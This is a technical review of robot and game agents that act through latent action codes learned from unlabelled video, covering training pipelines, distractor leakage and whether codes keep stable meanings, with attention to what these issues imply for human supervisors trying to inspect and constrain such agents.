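# Oversight and constraint of agents that act through latent action codes learned from video

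## How agents come to act through codes learned from video

A latent action code is a vector or token that a machine-learning model infers from two frames of video to summarise the change between them. Researchers use these codes to train robots and game-playing agents on video that has no record of the commands behind the motion. A network called the latent policy learns to output a code for what the agent sees, and a second, small network called the action decoder turns that code into controls such as joint angles, gripper force or key presses. The codes are learned in training, not defined by engineers beforehand, and the method does not guarantee that a person can tell what a given code will make the machine do. Anyone supervising such an agent therefore needs to know where the codes come from and whether the agent still uses them when it acts.

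### Plenty of video, few recorded actions

The usual way to teach an agent by example is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy on pairs (o, a), where o is what an expert saw and a is the command the expert gave. The policy learns to output a when it receives o. Video alone is not enough for this method because it contains the frames but not the commands.

*From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation learned from video, describes robot trajectories with synchronised actions as expensive, slow to gather and hard to scale, even when many groups pool their robots. Footage of people handling objects, by contrast, is plentiful in large research collections and on the open web. Recorded commands are also specific to one robot's body. Seven joint angles recorded for one arm do not transfer to an arm with different joints, and footage of a human hand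 includes no joint commands.

In *Moto*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024) pretrained a robot policy on about 109,000 robot videos without using the action labels, and in one experiment added 105,000 clips of human hands. They collected only 90 labelled demonstrations for their tests on a physical arm. Pretraining raised the arm's average success rate across three tasks from 23 to 60 per cent. With ten trials per task, that is a rise from 7 successes in 30 to 18, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result helps explain why others adopted the approach.

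An older method, used by the 2022 game-playing agent VPT, trains a model on a modest labelled dataset to predict the real action between two frames, then uses its predictions to label a large amount of web footage. The predictions are in real units, which makes them considerably easier to check. But the method needs enough labelled data to train a good predictor, and footage in which the actor uses the same controls the agent needs to learn. Latent action models give up the real units to avoid both requirements.

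### Four steps from frames to controls

Schmidt and Jiang (2023) introduced the now standard form of this pipeline in *Learning to Act Without Actions*. They called their method LAPO and tested it on 16 video games.

It begins with two networks. The inverse dynamics model I looks at a frame o and a later frame o′ and outputs a code z = I(o, o′). The forward dynamics model F receives the earlier frame and the code and predicts the later frame. Gradient descent adjusts both at once to make this quantity small, on average, over all the frame pairs in the video:

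‖o′ − F(o, I(o, o′))‖²

This is the squared distance between the actual next frame and F's prediction of it. Only I receives o′ as input, so anything F predicts correctly that it could not have predicted from o alone must come through z. The expression does not include the agent's true action.

As it stands, the loss has a useless solution. If the code can be as large as a picture, the loss is exactly zero when I outputs o′ itself and F passes its second input straight through, and neither network learns anything about actions. To prevent this, designers put a bottleneck on z, which restricts how much information it can carry. Since F already has o, a narrow code is best used to describe the difference between the frames. If nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the shortest description of that difference is often the agent's action. For example, "one step left" is enough to redraw a maze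 with the character one square over. Schmidt and Jiang offered this as a hypothesis, and in their games the codes often formed clusters that matched the true actions.

The most common bottleneck is rounding to a codebook, a finite list of vectors c₁, …, c_m. The inverse model outputs a vector e, and the system passes only the nearest codebook entry to the forward model. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the inverse model from learning, so the backward pass copies the gradient from the chosen entry directly to e, as if no rounding had happened (the "straight-through" estimator). Further loss terms pull the entries and the inverse model's outputs towards each other.

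A token chosen from a codebook of m entries can carry at most log₂ m bits. Chen and colleagues use 128 entries and eight tokens for each pair of frames, which comes to 56 bits. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, so the tokens can't hold a copy of a frame. But eight tokens can combine in about 7 × 10¹⁶ ways, far too many for anyone to review one by one, even though the codebook is short.

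Both of Schmidt and Jiang's models can use earlier frames, so the same code could come to stand for different actions in different situations. They also used rounding to discourage this. A short list of codes forces the inverse model to reuse its entries across the whole game, which makes stable meanings more likely but does not guarantee them.

Some designers leave the code continuous instead of rounding it to an entry in a finite list, and limit the information it carries by adding a penalty or giving it few dimensions. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, describe the choice between continuous and rounded codes as an open dispute, and cite experiments in which continuous codes with a wider bottleneck predicted the real actions better and produced better policies. If that result holds generally, it would make oversight harder, because a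 finite list of codes is much easier to inspect. The width of the bottleneck needs care in any case, because too wide a bottleneck lets the code carry details of the future frame itself, while too narrow a one leaves the code unable to describe the motion.

Once both models are trained, the second step is to run the inverse model over the whole video collection, labeling every pair of frames with a code. The codes were learned during training and have no predefined meaning.

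The inverse model cannot drive the agent because it needs the later frame, which an agent that has yet to act does not have. The third step therefore trains the latent policy π to predict the code z from the present observation o alone, by ordinary behaviour cloning with the inverse model's codes as labels. Schmidt and Jiang minimise ‖π(o) − z‖². Squared error is lowest when the policy predicts the average of its targets, so if the experts in the video went left half the time and right half the time from the same spot, the ideal policy outputs a point midway between two codes, which may not correspond to anything the experts did.

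The fourth step trains an action decoder d on a small dataset with recorded actions. The inverse model supplies the code for each transition, and d learns to map that code to the recorded action. The finished agent computes d(π(o)). About 200 labelled transitions were enough in the LAPO games. Where the agent can practise and collect rewards, reinforcement learning can then tune the policy and decoder together.

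The decoder is trained on codes that the inverse model infers after seeing what happened next, but in use it receives codes that the policy has to predict. One way to reduce this mismatch is to fine-tune the policy and decoder jointly against the recorded commands, as *EgoLAM* (2026) does for a robot with seven-dimensional commands. The loss in that stage scores only the final command, so the policy's codes can change meaning, and a supervisor who had compiled a dictionary of codes would have to check it again afterwards. *PoLAR* (2026) compares joint fine-tuning with freezing the latent policy and training only the module that produces the controls, an alternative that leaves such a dictionary intact.

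Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, object to training the parts in sequence. They argue that a code that is good for predicting the next frame may be hard for a policy to predict and hard for a decoder to turn into precise motion. Their system trains the inverse model, policy and decoder together. Done naively, this makes the codes collapse, because the policy's loss pushes them towards whatever is easiest to predict and they lose information about the motion. To avoid this, Hsu and Stone alternate between updating the dynamics models and updating the policy, freezing one while they update the other, and align both to the features of a fixed vision model.

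A code usually covers several commands, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor the codes. Hsu and Stone's decoder turns each code into a sequence of k robot actions, and Chen and colleagues space their video frames so that three or five actions fall between one frame and the next.

### From ILPO to the robot models of 2026

The idea predates the standard recipe. In 2019, CLASP learned continuous codes from video of a robot pushing objects and used them to plan towards a goal image. The same year, ILPO learned a small set of discrete codes from demonstrations without actions. It had no inverse model, so for each transition it tried every code, kept the one whose predicted next state was most accurate, and updated the forward model for that code alone. This can create a feedback loop in which a code that predicts well early gets all the training and keeps being chosen, until only a few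 codes are in use. Schmidt and Jiang report that ILPO broke down when they trained it on more than one level of a game at a time. Their inverse model avoids this competition between codes by computing a code from the observed transition.

Genie, from 2024, applied the method to very large collections of video and used the codes as the controls of a generated, playable world. It showed that the method scales but did not connect the codes to a robot's motors. LAPA, published later that year, brought the codes to robots that follow written instructions. Moto did the same at nearly the same time, using a network that predicts sequences of codes the way a language model predicts words. By 2025, several large robot models, including UniVLA, GO-1 and Nvidia's GR00T N1, had adopted discrete codes of this kind.

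Work in 2026 has begun to question the first step of the pipeline. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use a single large video generator, which can already predict how a scene will unfold, as both the inverse and forward model. Because the generator can produce a plausible future from the first frame alone, it learns to ignore the code, which is the opposite of the copying problem. To prevent this, they train it on pairs of clips that begin with the same frame but move differently, for instance because one pauses halfway. Everything else about the two prediction problems is identical, so only the code can account for the difference.

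### Where the code sits when the robot moves

Overseeing any of these systems requires knowing whether the code still exists at run time and, if so, whether the controls depend on it. The published systems differ sharply in this respect, but their names don't distinguish them because nearly all use the term "latent actions".

In systems with run-time codes, the policy outputs a code and the decoder computes the control from it. LAPO works this way, as does Hsu and Stone's system, where the code is the decoder's only input, so the camera image can affect the motors only through the code. *EgoLAM* has the same structure. In *PoLAR*'s smaller experiments, the decoder also receives the robot's joint readings. UniVLA's policy uses the codes as its output vocabulary, and a light decoder converts them to controls. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity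 Supervision* (2026) trains one policy to predict 16 codes in a row and gives each type of robot its own small decoder. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) also generates codes for control, one for each step of a short run of actions.

In systems with pretraining-only codes, the policy learns from codes during pretraining, but the deployed robot does not compute them. LAPA first trains a robot policy to predict codes from images and instructions. It then replaces the output layer that produced the codes with a new one for real actions, and fine-tunes the policy on labelled demonstrations. *ConLA* (2026) follows the same plan because, according to the paper, codes do not correspond to actual movements of the robot's hand and so cannot drive it directly. In its experiments on physical robots, *CLAW* (2026) trains a policy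 on codes, freezes the vision part, and retrains the rest on true actions. This kind of pretraining does not always help. In the same experiments, two other methods for learning codes did no better than a policy trained without codes. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0 as a foundation model for robots. It also uses codes to extract a training signal from unlabelled web video, and predicts robot actions when deployed.

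Many recent designs belong to neither group, because they compute a code at run time but use it as one input among several, so it influences the robot's actions without determining them. The policy of Li and colleagues generates codes and motor commands side by side, and the part that produces the commands uses both the predicted code and the encoded image and instruction at every layer. *LaWAM* (2026) feeds the predicted code to its forward model, which predicts the scene a little later, and uses that prediction as a subgoal to guide the next run of actions. RotVLA and ALAM, two systems in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, generate codes and robot actions together, and in ALAM the robot executes only the actions.

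Moto can use codes at run time, but it can also act without them. Its fine-tuned network can write out a sequence of codes and then compute actions with access to those codes. During fine-tuning, however, Chen and colleagues randomly cut half of the connections from the action outputs to the codes, partly so that the robot could run faster by skipping the codes. The network still produces actions when the codes are replaced by blanks. When the researchers left the codes out of fine-tuning entirely, the robot did worse than the full system but better than one that had never had the pretraining. A supervisor who read Moto's codes would therefore see something related to the arm's next movement, but could not be sure that different codes would change that movement.

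An experimenter can tell these designs apart by holding the image fixed, swapping one code for another, and recording the control. If the control changes with the code, a rule about codes also constrains behaviour. If the control barely changes, the rule has little effect on behaviour. If there is no code to swap, overseers can supervise only the control itself.

Run-time codes have recently returned because they help robots learn and perform, not because designers want to make oversight easier. Hsu and Stone want them because they let a robot learn from many videos and a handful of labelled demonstrations. Li and colleagues want conditioning codes because their robots succeed more often with them. Designers will presumably drop the codes again if mapping images directly to motor commands works better.

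### What a supervisor would have to do

Ordinary robot commands, by contrast, have meanings that are fixed before anyone trains a policy. A joint angle is in degrees and a gripping force is in newtons. A technician can therefore set a limit in advance, such as a maximum force for a gripper that handles glass, and enforce it on any policy that runs on that machine. A joint angle within its limits can still drive the robot's elbow into a bystander, but a technician can use the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments to calculate where the elbow will be.

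Code number 57 is only a position on a list that one training run produced, and another run on the same video may divide up the motions differently. But codes might describe actions at a better level, since "close the hand" is much nearer to what a person would want to permit or forbid than seven numbers per time step. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on three tasks.

The supervisor has to know what a code will make the machine do before it moves. The forward model can help somewhat, because it predicts an image of the result from the current frame and a code. Chen and colleagues show the same tokens producing similar motions from different starting frames and on different robots, but these are selected examples. The decoder may also produce a different motion from the one the forward model predicts.

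The supervisor also has to be able to forbid actions, either by removing codes from the list or by blocking controls after the decoder produces them. Removing codes works only where the controls depend on them, while blocking controls works in every design, including those that have discarded their codes. Zheng and colleagues note that workspace limits and collision checks can be added even to a policy that maps images directly to actions, although such a policy offers no natural point at which to check a plan before the robot moves. A code used at run time could provide that point.

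Finally, the supervisor has to check whether the code had its intended effect. Every error in the chain shows up at this step: a mislabeled code, a policy that predicted a code between two others, or a decoder that turned the right code into the wrong motion. By then the arm has already moved, so verification can only limit the damage to what the motion from one code can cause.

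## Codes that record visible change instead of what the agent did

The loss that trains the inverse and forward models counts every pixel equally, whatever caused it to change. Suppose a curtain blows in the background while a robot arm reaches for a cup. The forward model cannot predict the curtain's movement from the current frame alone, so it can get that information only from the code. Encoding the curtain's movement therefore lowers the loss, just as encoding the arm's movement does.

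Researchers call visible change exogenous when the agent did not cause it. Typical examples are camera shake, passers-by and changes in light. Schmidt and Jiang's hypothesis that codes will tend to match actions is plausible where there is little exogenous change, as in footage of one robot arm from a fixed camera, but web video contains a lot of it.

### Principal components of everything that moves

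To find out what the loss favours, Zhang and colleagues replaced both networks with matrices, which makes the problem solvable by hand. They describe each frame as a vector o and suppose that the next frame is

o′ = o + q + e

where q is the change that the agent causes and e is the exogenous change. The inverse model becomes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts Ao + Bz. Training adjusts the four matrices A, B, C and D. Substituting one equation into the other gives the prediction error:

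[o − (A + BC + BD)o] + [(q + e) − BD(q + e)]

Assume for now that the changes q and e are uncorrelated with the current frame. The two brackets then do not interact on average, and the expected loss is the sum of their squared lengths. A appears only in the left bracket and has no width limit, so training can choose it to make that bracket zero. What remains is the average of

‖(q + e) − BD(q + e)‖²

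The product BD compresses the total change into the narrow code and expands it again. Minimising this expression is principal component analysis, a standard technique that here keeps the directions in which q + e has the largest variance, as many as the code has room for. The remaining loss is the sum of the variances along the directions the code drops. The loss depends on q and e only through their sum, so minimising it cannot separate them.

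Suppose each frame consists of two numbers, the positions of a gripper and a curtain. Between frames, the gripper's position changes with variance 1 and the curtain's, independently, with variance 4. If the code is a single number, storing the gripper's movement gives a loss of 4, storing the curtain's gives a loss of 1, and storing a blend gives a loss in between. Training therefore produces a code that records only the curtain's movement, which the agent does not control, and predicting the gripper's movement from it is no better than guessing. With a code of two numbers the loss falls to 0, but any invertible mixture of the two movements does equally well, so neither number has to correspond to the gripper.

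Camera shake is harder to separate from the agent's movement because it moves everything in the picture. If a shake that shifts both positions by the same amount replaces the blowing curtain, again with a total variance of 4, the best one-number code weights the first position by 0.79 and the second by 0.62. About 14 per cent of the code's variance then comes from the gripper's own movement. The leftover loss is 0.44, lower than before, although the code still mostly follows the camera. Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the codes describe the agent.

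The amount of exogenous change matters less than its structure. Sensor noise that affects every direction equally adds the same amount to each variance and doesn't change their ranking, so the best code stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which used frames of 128 numbers and actions of 8, sensor noise half as strong as the agent's signal did almost no harm. As the example predicts, the code captured the agent's movement first when other agents' movement was half as strong as the agent's signal, but captured the other agents' movement first when it was twice as strong. No code width excluded their movement in the second case.

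Training fixes only the sum A + BC + BD, so the code can also contain an arbitrary amount of the current frame, which A then cancels. The same movement in two kitchens could therefore get two different codes. Zhang and colleagues prove that randomly altering the frames prevents this in the linear case, provided that the inverse model's two frames share one alteration and the forward model's frames share another. The code then depends only on the difference between the frames, so "nothing moved" has the same code everywhere. But that difference still depends on q + e, so the code still includes the curtain's movement.

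Skilled demonstrators act on what they see, which breaks the assumption that the change is uncorrelated with the current frame. Zhang and colleagues split recorded behaviour into a part that the current frame determines and a random part. The forward model can learn the determined part directly from the frame, so the code has to carry only the random part. In their simulations, the code held less information about the action when the demonstrator was more predictable. If every hand in a video collection closes on reaching a door handle, the forward model can predict the closing from the frame, and a supervisor looking for a code that means "close" may not find one. Zhang and colleagues recommend data from more random behaviour, which is hard to find in video whose appeal is that it shows skilled people.

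Changes in real frames do not simply add together, since an arm that passes in front of a cup hides it, and the networks in use are not linear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear analysis differs from these conditions. Their result is best read as an account of what the loss favours, and experiments are needed to determine whether large networks follow it.

### Leakage from the next frame

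Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, begin a step earlier, with how frames arise. They divide the state of the world in two. The endogenous state s is what matters for controlling the agent, such as the pose of the arm, and the action a moves it to s′. The exogenous state ξ is everything else, and it moves to ξ′ by its own rules, whatever the agent does. A frame is o = h(s, ξ), where h stands for the camera together with any network that processes the image. The formal name for this set-up is an exogenous block Markov decision process. It gives the two kinds of change exact definitions:

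q = h(s′, ξ) − h(s, ξ)

e = h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)

The agent's part of the change o′ − o is how the frame would have changed if the surroundings had stood still, and the exogenous part is the rest.

Lee and colleagues then prove that if the exogenous change varies in every direction of the frame's vector space, every code that minimises the linear loss depends on ξ′, the future state of the surroundings. If a code that minimised the loss were independent of ξ′, the forward model would miss all the variation in o′ that ξ′ causes, including the part in directions the code can influence. An inverse model that copied that part into the code would remove this error and leave the others unchanged. This would lower the loss, so the original code could not have minimised it.

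This result shows only that the leak is not zero. It does not show that the leak is large, and sensor noise alone meets the condition. The formal model also excludes the common case where the camera's motion depends on what the agent does. In first-person video, for example, the camera often turns because the wearer is looking at the object they are about to grasp.

Lee and colleagues measured the leak in LAPA, the robot model that pretrains on codes and then discards them. They used robot videos that other researchers had copied with different simulated robot bodies performing the same motions. They gave the inverse model the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the substitute, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original current frame. If the code described only the motion, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position,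 but it looked like the substitute. Measured against the true next frame, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than LAPA's normal reconstruction, or roughly 5.4 times the squared error. Measured against the swapped frame, it was only 1.9 decibels worse than LAPA's normal reconstruction of the substitute robot's video, or roughly 1.5 times the squared error.

No robot changes its body between two frames of an ordinary video, so the test gave the inverse model a pair unlike anything in its training data. The test shows that the codes can carry the appearance of the next frame, but it is less informative about how much of that appearance they carry on normal footage. The size of the leak also varies between models. LAPA's prediction was about 4 decibels closer to the swapped frame than to the true one. When Lee and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on a smaller dataset, the difference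 was 0.69 decibels, still distinguishable from zero over five training runs.

The theory was also tested on nonlinear networks in a small grid world. A square moves through the top three rows of a 4 by 4 grid while the pixels in the bottom row switch on and off at random, and the codebook has five entries for four possible moves. With a dark bottom row, the standard method worked as well as the improved ones. As the random pixels grew brighter, its codes increasingly described the bottom row. The square always follows the same winding path, so the forward model could in principle predict its next position without any code, which leaves the codebook free to encode the random pixels. Expert video could have the same effect if the expert's next move is similarly predictable.

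### What distractors do to trained agents

A code can contain a lot of background and still produce a competent agent if the decoder can pick out the useful part. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how often that works. They used the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, hop and walk in front of moving video while the camera shakes and the bodies change colour. They recorded 5,000 expert runs for each of four tasks and chose the hardest level of distraction at which ordinary behaviour cloning, with every action label available, still matched the expert. A score of 1 matches that cloned agent's performance, so a low score points to a problem with the codes rather than difficulty seeing the body.

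Cloning the few labelled runs worked better than using LAPO's codes. Nikulin and colleagues concluded that with distractors a bottleneck may have the opposite of its intended effect, because the background can be simpler to describe than the agent's actions. They also found that rounding to a codebook lowered the quality of the codes even on clean video, and they advise against it for real-world footage.

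Their modified version, LAOM, predicts compact features instead of pixels, compares frames up to ten steps apart and randomly alters the images during training. It also widens the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A linear probe, a simple linear predictor that tests what information a code carries, then recovered the true actions eight times as well. The agents improved by a factor of two at most, and did only slightly better than cloning from the labelled runs alone. Nikulin and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that a probe measures whether the action is present somewhere in the code. A code of 8,192 numbers has room for the whole scene, and the policy has to learn to predict all of it. A supervisor who reads such a code has the same difficulty, because the action is mixed in with everything else that moved.

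A small number of action labels made a far larger difference. Nikulin and colleagues trained LAOM to also predict the real action from the code, using labels for at most 2.5 per cent of the data. Average performance rose by a factor of 4.3 (their abstract gives 4.2), to a score of 0.44. This required no extra labels, because the pipeline already needs them to train the action decoder. Supervision also allowed narrower codes. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16 per cent with supervision and by 63 per cent without it.

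The gain did not carry over to new bodies. When the supervised system trained on three simulated bodies and received labels only for the fourth, it did no better than a policy trained from scratch to imitate those labels. Nikulin and colleagues also tuned their settings against the true actions, which a developer working from web video would not have, so their scores are closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect.

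An overlapping team measured the effect again in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025). On clean video from the same four tasks, LAPO's average score was 0.35. It fell to 0.13 with moving video in the background, a factor of 2.7, and to 0.08 when camera motion and colour changes were added, a factor of 4.4. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, the normalised success rate fell from 0.65 to 0.31. Distractors are not the whole problem, since LAPO scored 0.06 on the hardest task, a walking humanoid, even with clean video.

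### Intention, command, physical effect and visible effect

Those experiments concern codes that contain too much information. A code can also contain too little, because much of what an agent does never shows in an image. An action involves an intention (what the agent is trying to bring about), a command (what goes to its motors or muscles), a physical effect (the resulting change in the world), and a visible effect (the resulting change in the image). Training on frames produces codes that describe the visible effect, so a supervisor has to infer the other three.

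Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, explain why that inference can fail. They describe a chain in which the action a and the uncontrolled causes ξ produce a physical change, and the camera then turns the physical change into a visible one:

Δs = T(s, a, ξ)

Δx = R(s, Δs, ξ)

Recovering an agent's action from video has been compared to recovering a number from its square. If the square is 1, the number may have been 1 or −1, and the square alone can't determine which. Similarly, different physical changes can produce the same picture, and different combinations of action and outside cause can produce the same physical change. For example, a cart that rolls forward a metre may have moved because the robot pushed it or because someone out of view pulled it.

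A larger network cannot recover what the agent did if the frames don't show it. A hand straining at a stuck jar lid barely moves, and when a finger presses a switch for a machine in the next room, the video shows only the finger's motion. Longer clips sometimes help. A gripper holding a glass with 5 newtons of force looks the same as one holding it with 30 until the glass breaks, so a model that received the later frames could tell them apart. But a code usually covers only a fraction of a second.

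Nam and colleagues' chain omits intention, which is the hardest of the four to recover. Someone picking up a kitchen knife makes much the same initial movement whether they mean to put it in a drawer or threaten a flatmate. A code learned from video of either case would describe a hand closing on a handle and lifting.

Action labels only partly solve this problem. *CLAW* points out that a recorded command is not the same as the transition it produced. A robot ordered to move its hand ten centimetres forward may stop after two because it has hit a wall. A code that correctly described the two-centimetre movement would score poorly on a probe trained to predict the command, because the score measures agreement with commands.

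The distinction matters because a supervisor's rules can concern commands, physical effects or intentions. "Never squeeze harder than 10 newtons" is about a command, "never knock anyone over" is about a physical effect, and "never help a burglar" depends on intention. A rule written in codes most directly limits how the picture may change. In Lee and colleagues' tests on real robot video, no version of the codes predicted the wrist's rotation or the gripper's opening better than guessing the average would, which they attribute to the small scale of the training. The training loss would be another reason to expect this, since an opening gripper changes very few pixels, even when it drops what it was holding.

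Nam and colleagues conclude that a model trained without action labels should not try to recover the true action. Their model instead summarizes every visible change in the scene, and a few labels can later connect that summary to commands. It divides the picture into a grid of 196 patches, assigns the change in each patch to an entry in a shared codebook, and combines the patches into one continuous code. An action decoder trained on 32 labelled runs then converts this code and the current image into a real action. On the same distracting tasks, LAPO's codes were slightly easier for a policy to predict from the current frame, but the new codes translated into real actions with much lower error. A developer who monitors only how easily a policy predicts the codes can therefore pick codes that translate less accurately into actions. Nam and colleagues also state that individual codebook entries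 need not correspond to actions.

### What each remedy asks of a person

If the video frames do not determine who the agent is, someone has to supply that information, and the proposed remedies differ mainly in the form it takes.

The least demanding option is to replace pixels with the features of a pretrained vision network. Lee and colleagues show that the strength of exogenous change is the product of how often the surroundings change and how strongly the image representation responds when they do. Developers can't alter how often the surroundings change in existing video, but they can choose a representation that responds less. DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without labels, tends to respond to objects more than to texture. This approach requires people only to choose the network. However, the features represent a bystander's hand as well as the agent's, and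 they carry no information about which hand is the agent's.

Optical flow is an estimate of how each part of the image moves between two frames. A pretrained estimator computes it, and the code must then predict both the flow and the next frame. This removes the incentive to encode changes in colour and lighting, without requiring annotated video. Background movement also produces flow, so designers who use flow on busy scenes add masks to mark the agent.

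Another approach uses recordings of the same event in two different surroundings. The model infers a code from one recording and uses it to predict the next frame in the other, so only information common to both helps. Lee and colleagues prove that in the linear case, with suitably normalised data, this method keeps the directions of change that correlate most strongly across the pair. The method requires synchronised cameras or simulated copies, which web video does not have. Two cameras in the same room would also both film a passer-by, so the code could still record that person's movement.

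Klepach and colleagues split each frame into "slots", vectors that each represent one object or region, and learn codes from the slots that belong to the agent. One reason they give for this approach is that sources such as YouTube have no action labels. But to choose the right slots, they train a predictor on a small set of labelled runs and keep the slots that predict the actions best, so the method still needs some recorded actions.

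*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) requires something simpler, a box around the agent in the first frame. A general-purpose segmentation model then follows the agent's pixels through the clip, and the training loss counts errors only on those pixels. Encoding the background no longer lowers the loss, so training doesn't push it into the code.

More than one laboratory has now tested several of these remedies on the Distracting Control Suite. The scores below are relative to an expert or to an agent cloned from full labels. The set-ups differ, so scores are only safely comparable within a column.

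| Remedy | Klepach and colleagues, four tasks, moving background | Fechner and colleagues, four tasks, all distractors | Lee and colleagues, one task, colour and viewpoint drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LAPO or similar) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Image encoder trained alongside | – | – | 0.15 |
| Optical flow | – | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Paired scenes | – | – | 0.16 |
| Object slots | 0.24 | 0.05 | – |
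| Mask on the agent's pixels | 0.24 | 0.36 | – |
| Some action labels | – | 0.57 | 0.15 |

The results differ between columns. Slots nearly doubled the score in the paper that introduced them but lowered it when Fechner and colleagues ran them as a rival method. Flow scored highest in one study and was almost useless in another. In Lee and colleagues' column, the remedies are within one standard deviation of each other, so their order means little. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the distractors, since Lee and colleagues had no video playing behind the body, and some from the width of the codes, since Lee and colleagues used 8 numbers and Fechner and colleagues used 128. Labels were clearly best in the only one of these studies that compared them with masks. On robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, however, Fechner and colleagues' masks reached a normalised success rate of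 0.84 and slots 0.83, against 0.78 for labels and 0.64 for plain LAPO.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on real robot video, pretrained features, paired scenes and action labels all stopped the leak in the swap test, but they differed in how much they improved the reading of the hand's movement from the code. On a scale where 1 means no better than guessing the average, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.36 with paired scenes, 0.32 with pretrained features and 0.12 with action labels. Keeping the surroundings out of a code does not by itself make it record the action, and the scores above do not separate the two. The label result is somewhat flattering, because training had already rewarded the codes for predicting the same actions that the probe measured.

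Each remedy also determines what "action" means. Labels push the code towards representing the command, while a mask pushes it towards the visible motion of the agent's own body. Suppose a robot's elbow sweeps a glass off a table. The original loss counts every pixel, so it rewards the code for recording the falling glass. A loss restricted to the robot's pixels does not, because the glass lies outside the mask. Fechner and colleagues leave the full image available to both models so that the models can use objects the agent touches to predict how the agent will move. This helps predict the arm's motion, but it does not reward a code for distinguishing a sweep that breaks the glass from one that misses it, unless the arm itself moves differently.

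## Whether a code keeps its meaning across scenes and training runs

Even a code that recorded only the agent's own movement could mean different things in different scenes. If a supervisor sees a robot close its gripper while carrying out code 12 in one kitchen, the training loss gives no reason to expect that code 12 will close the gripper in another kitchen, or in the same kitchen after the developer retrains the model. The loss scores each prediction separately and never compares the codes for different transitions.

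Researchers treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and training objective determine the codes, up to renaming. Renaming alone does little harm. If a second model uses 40 wherever the first used 12, the supervisor only has to look up each code once more. The problem is serious when a model changes what its codes mean between scenes, or when two models group motions differently, so that no dictionary can translate one model's codes into the other's.

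### Three requirements for a stable code

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, imagines an agent with a finite list of actions. It sees a frame x, picks an action a with probability π(a | x), and the next frame is x′ = g(x, a), with no chance and no outside influence. Passing x and x′ to the inverse model gives a map v from a frame and an action to a code, and he sets three requirements for it:

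- Determinism: the same action in the same frame always receives the same code.
- Disentanglement: the code depends on the action alone, so that v(x, a) = v(a).
- Informativeness: two different actions never share a code.

His example of a code that breaks the requirement of disentanglement has two frames, x₀ and x₁, and two actions:

v(x₀, left) = 1, v(x₀, right) = 2

v(x₁, left) = 2, v(x₁, right) = 1

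The forward model predicts the next frame perfectly from these codes because it also receives the current frame, which determines whether 1 means left or right. But if a supervisor tested the robot in x₀ and then forbade code 1 to keep it from moving left, the robot could still move left in x₁ and could no longer move right there.

The decoder also becomes more complicated when a code's meaning depends on the scene. If the code depends only on the action, the decoder can be a short lookup table from codes to commands. If it also depends on the frame, the decoder needs the image as a second input, and Lachapelle expects it to need more labelled data. As a rough test, if a decoder given only the code does well in one room and badly in another, the codes have probably changed meaning between the rooms.

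### What the theorem assumes

Lachapelle proves that a modified version of the usual loss meets all three requirements under four assumptions. His inverse model outputs a probability q for each code instead of a single choice, and the loss adds a penalty on the entropy H of those probabilities, which is zero only when one code has all the probability:

‖x′ − F(x, z)‖² + β H(q)

Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the transitions and the codes z that the inverse model might choose. The result applies to the exact minimum with unlimited data, and the model must have at least as many codes as actions.

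The proof uses the fact that the forward model's error and the inverse model's entropy can reach zero together, so both are zero at the minimum. Zero entropy means that the inverse model is certain of one code for each transition. If the scene changes gradually while the action stays the same, such as moving left, the probability of code 1 varies continuously. Because that probability can only be 0 or 1, it cannot change, and moving left keeps the same code throughout. Left and right must also have different codes. If they shared one, the forward model would have to predict the same next frame for both in a scene where the agent might do either. The real next frames differ, so its error could not be zero.

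Each assumption supports one step of that argument. Robot video meets some of them better than others.

When an arm moves through empty space, a small change in the starting scene makes only a small change in an action's result. This is not true around contact with an object, where a gripper that closes a centimetre further to the right may miss the handle of a cup.

The set-up assumes that, in any scene, different actions lead to different next frames. Video of manipulation regularly breaks this assumption because, as the previous section explained, a tighter grip on a glass looks the same as a loose one. The set-up also excludes exogenous change, which is common in web video, and uses a finite list of actions, which only approximates a robot's continuously varying commands.

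The proof assumes that the scenes in which the agent takes a given action form one connected piece. Long recordings of one arm, on one bench, from one camera may come close to meeting this condition. Collections that pool several laboratories do not, because they have no footage of scenes in between, for example, a bench in one building and a kitchen in another. The proof then applies to each piece separately, so moving left has one code throughout the laboratory and one throughout the kitchen, but the two codes may differ.

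A code can change meaning between scenes if the recordings contain no scene in which the demonstrator might take either of two actions. For example, a mobile robot closes its gripper near objects and drives its wheels along corridors, and the recordings may never show both in the same scene. The model could then give both actions the same code and rely on the forward model to distinguish them using the picture. A supervisor who approved that code after watching the robot drive would also have approved closing the gripper.

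The result fails more completely when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, which is the extreme case of the predictable demonstrators in the previous section. The forward model then needs no code, so the inverse model can output code 1 for every transition without making the predictions worse. No scene in such data appears with two different actions, except perhaps at the border between scenes where the demonstrator takes one action and scenes where they take another. A forward model whose predictions could only change gradually from scene to scene might still need the code along that border, but a neural network's predictions can change very steeply.

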